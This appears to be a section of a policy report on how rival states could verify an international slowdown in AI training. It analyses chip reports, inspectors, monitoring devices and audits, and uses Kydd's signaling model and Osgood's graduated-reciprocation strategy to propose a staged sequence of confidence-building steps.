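Monitoring devices create a similar risk for a cheating state, but only on the chips that carry them. Many of the devices are not ready yet, and a state that promises to accept them later gives up nothing in the meantime. A cheating state that expects to win the race before they are ready would willingly make the same promise.

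A cheating state loses very little by submitting a false compute report until an auditor arrives, so a state's decision to let outsiders compare its report with factory and sales records is much more informative than the report itself.

### Pairs that cover each other's gaps

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that each contained multiple policies, with up to a hundred in a single document. Patell and Guest think that layering several measures might reassure an adversary when no single one would. Layering works only if the measures have different weaknesses.

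A cheating state can break the cap at a declared site or a hidden one, and it will prefer whichever is safer. Suppose inspectors and devices each have a 60 percent chance of catching a violation in time at a declared site and no chance at a hidden one. If the two work independently, using both raises the chance to 84 percent at declared sites but leaves it at zero at hidden ones, so the state will cheat at a hidden site.

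Now suppose the state pairs inspectors with a report that auditors check against factory output and chip sales. The audit has a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation at a declared site and a 45 percent chance of exposing a hidden stock. Together the two measures catch 64 percent of violations at declared sites and 45 percent at hidden ones. Both figures are above the 40 percent that the example requires. These odds are invented, and 45 percent is optimistic given how poorly outsiders can count China's smuggled and domestic chips. But a hidden program would usually be smaller and slower, so a lower chance of detection might be enough to deter it.

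| Pair | What they do for each other | Verdict (all J) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and inspectors | Inspectors test the list, and the list turns any omission into a breach | Cover each other's gaps |
| Reports and chip removal | An inventory taken beforehand shows what share of the stock is gone | Cover each other's gaps if auditors check the inventory |
| Chip removal and devices | Devices watch the remaining chips, and fewer chips need them | Cover gaps at declared sites only |
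| Chip removal and inspectors | Inspectors confirm the removal and have fewer sites left to visit | Cover gaps at declared sites only |
| Inspectors and devices | Devices watch between visits, and inspectors look for tampering | Mostly repeat the same assurance |
| Reports and devices | Readings test the reported workloads | Repeat the same assurance if the report only copies the readings |

Inspectors and devices may still be worth combining for a while, because good devices could later replace some inspectors and expose fewer secrets. But if inspectors, devices and auditors all start from the state's own list of data centers, none of them will find a data center the state left off. At least one check has to start from another source, such as a chip factory, a foreign supplier's accounts or a satellite image.

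### How large a first step must be

The state could also introduce the measures gradually and see how its rival responds. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how two distrustful states might build confidence this way, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested his model in a laboratory.

The game has two rounds, and in each round both states decide at the same time whether to cooperate. In AI, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing ahead. In the second round, if both states hold back, an honest state gets 2 and a cheat gets 1. If only one holds back, it gets −1, and the state that races gets 1 if it is honest and 2 if it is a cheat. If both race, each gets 0. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round compared with the second.

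Neither state knows whether the other is honest. Suppose each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is. Suppose also that honest states hold back in the first round and cheats do not, so that a state that holds back will be trusted by an honest partner in the second. The table gives each state's expected total over both rounds:

| First-round stakes (α) | Honest state holds back | Honest state races | Cheat holds back | Cheat races |
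|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When α is 0.2, a cheating state does better by imitating an honest one, because it gives up very little in the first round for a chance to exploit an honest partner later, when the stakes are five times higher. When α is 1, only an honest state holds back, so holding back is evidence of honesty. When α is 3, being exploited would do so much damage that even an honest state won't risk holding back.

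If t is the chance that the other state is honest, and is below one half, the first step separates the two types when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Smallest first step a cheat won't copy | Largest first step an honest state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The minimum falls as trust falls because a cheating state gains less from fooling a rival it expects to race anyway. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. In practice, no government could measure the stakes accurately enough to aim for a value between 0.20 and 0.25.

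Suppose a closed state wants to work up to a two-year slowdown, and trust is at 20 percent. If every month of restraint mattered equally, the first step would have to last ten to sixteen months. A 90-day pause would have an α of only about 0.12, and a cheating state would copy it. The first step might need to be even longer, because later months probably matter more as AI improves.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money. Honest players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, but nearly 85 percent when it was 2. In the second round, pairs of honest players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

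But the players cooperated much less than the model predicted. When the chance that a partner was honest was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of honest pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The players knew the payoffs and the exact chance that their partner was honest, which governments do not. They also moved at the same time, whereas an announcing state has to move before its rival. A well-chosen first step might therefore improve the odds of a deal without making one likely.

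### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought one side should begin with steps that would do it little harm if the other side ignored them. He set out this strategy, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in a 1962 book, and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes its rules. The initiator announces each step publicly before taking it and invites the other side to respond in some form. It takes greater risks only as the other side reciprocates, but keeps making gestures for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond at first.

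In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered production of strategic bombers to stop, and within ten days of Kennedy's speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline. The exchange stalled that autumn, as West Germany objected and an American election year approached.

It is unclear how far Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions* reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Neither country's gestures limited its later options, so a hostile government could have made the same ones.

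Small steps have this weakness in Kydd's model. Bidgood cites a related objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states. Wheeler argues that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a state that behaved well in the early rounds will still do so when the stakes are higher and opportunism is more tempting. Osgood revised his rules in 1980 to give the initiator more protection if the other side defected.

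*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* argues that when a rival promptly reciprocates every concession, even a hostile state has good reason to cooperate, so its cooperation reveals less about its aims. This is partly good news for an AI slowdown, since the rival benefits from a real halt whatever the motive. It becomes a problem if the rival later relaxes its checks because of the early halt.

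*Unilateral Initiatives*, an early discussion of the strategy, warns against steps so large that the other side cannot reciprocate. If China scrapped half its chips, for example, no American president could easily match it, and the exchange might end there.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, draw advice from three American and Soviet cases. They suggest discussing each step with the rival in private first, so that it looks less like propaganda, whereas Osgood wanted each step to come as a surprise. To encourage the rival to reciprocate, they recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse. They also advise the state to show publicly that it has kept its promises, even if nobody responds.

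In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the leader of the Soviet Union, a closed state, announced that his country would stop nuclear tests from August 6 until January 1, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Gorbachev had given up a year and a half of tests without getting the United States to stop, but because each extension had an end date, he could resume without breaking a promise.

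### One sequence for a closed state

Suppose a closed state halts training runs above 10²⁶ operations and wants its rival to do the same. It could set an end date for the halt, as Gorbachev did, and then quickly take a step that would be costly for a cheating state.

| Stage | What the state does | What it asks in return | Its position if it stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three months | Halts large runs, reports its total number of chips and hands over an encrypted list of sites | A matching chip report and a promise not to attack listed sites | It has lost up to three months of large training runs, but its site list is still locked |
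| 2. Ten months | Extends the halt, unlocks civilian sites that the rival picks at random, and admits auditors to its chip factories | A matching halt, equal access, and an amnesty for smuggled chips it lists | It keeps its chips, and each side knows more about the other |
| 3. Six months | Stores part of its main training cluster in a third country | The rival stores an equal share of its own | Both sides get their chips back |
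| 4. Renewed yearly | Limits chip production, accepts devices on large clusters and destroys the stored chips | The same from the rival, and matching safety research | It can remove the devices and lift the limit, but the destroyed chips are gone |

In the opening stage, the closed state offers more than it asks for. Yoder explains that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if its terms favor the other side, since a hostile state would also accept terms that favored it. But one-sided terms leave an honest state exposed, so it should offer them only briefly. If its rival hasn't stopped large training runs after three months, the honest state's own halt expires.

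The rival should not infer much from that first stage, because a cheating state would copy it. The second stage is long enough to fall within Kydd's range at 20 percent trust, and it combines inspectors with an audited report. A cheating state would have to let auditors compare its factories' output with its declared chips, without knowing which sites they would pick next. An honest state would permanently lose some secrets, but it can limit the damage by starting with data centers that have no military customers and opening no more sites than its rival does.

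For the storage stage to be reversible, the host country must return the chips on a fixed date unless it has proof of a breach. Six months is short enough that the chips will keep most of their value. The state should store chips from its best training cluster, since a cheating state would lose very little by retiring old ones.

The timing of the production limit matters because growing stocks of chips shorten the response window. In Gan's main example, a pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, and the first three stages here take 19 months. Gan finds that verified, matching safety research would make a pause sustainable for 25.5 months, so the two governments might begin that research in the second stage rather than the last.

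Destroying chips comes last because neither side could get them back if the agreement collapsed. The two governments could destroy their stored chips in ten equal batches, each completing one before either starts the next. If one side backed out, the other would have destroyed at most one extra batch, or a tenth of its stored chips.

A cheating state would probably leave during the second stage and blame foreign spying. An honest state might leave at the same point if its rival refused to open its sites, and outsiders could not easily tell the two apart. The rival can make a withdrawal more revealing by delivering everything it promised for that stage on time, because an honest state would then have fewer reasons to leave.
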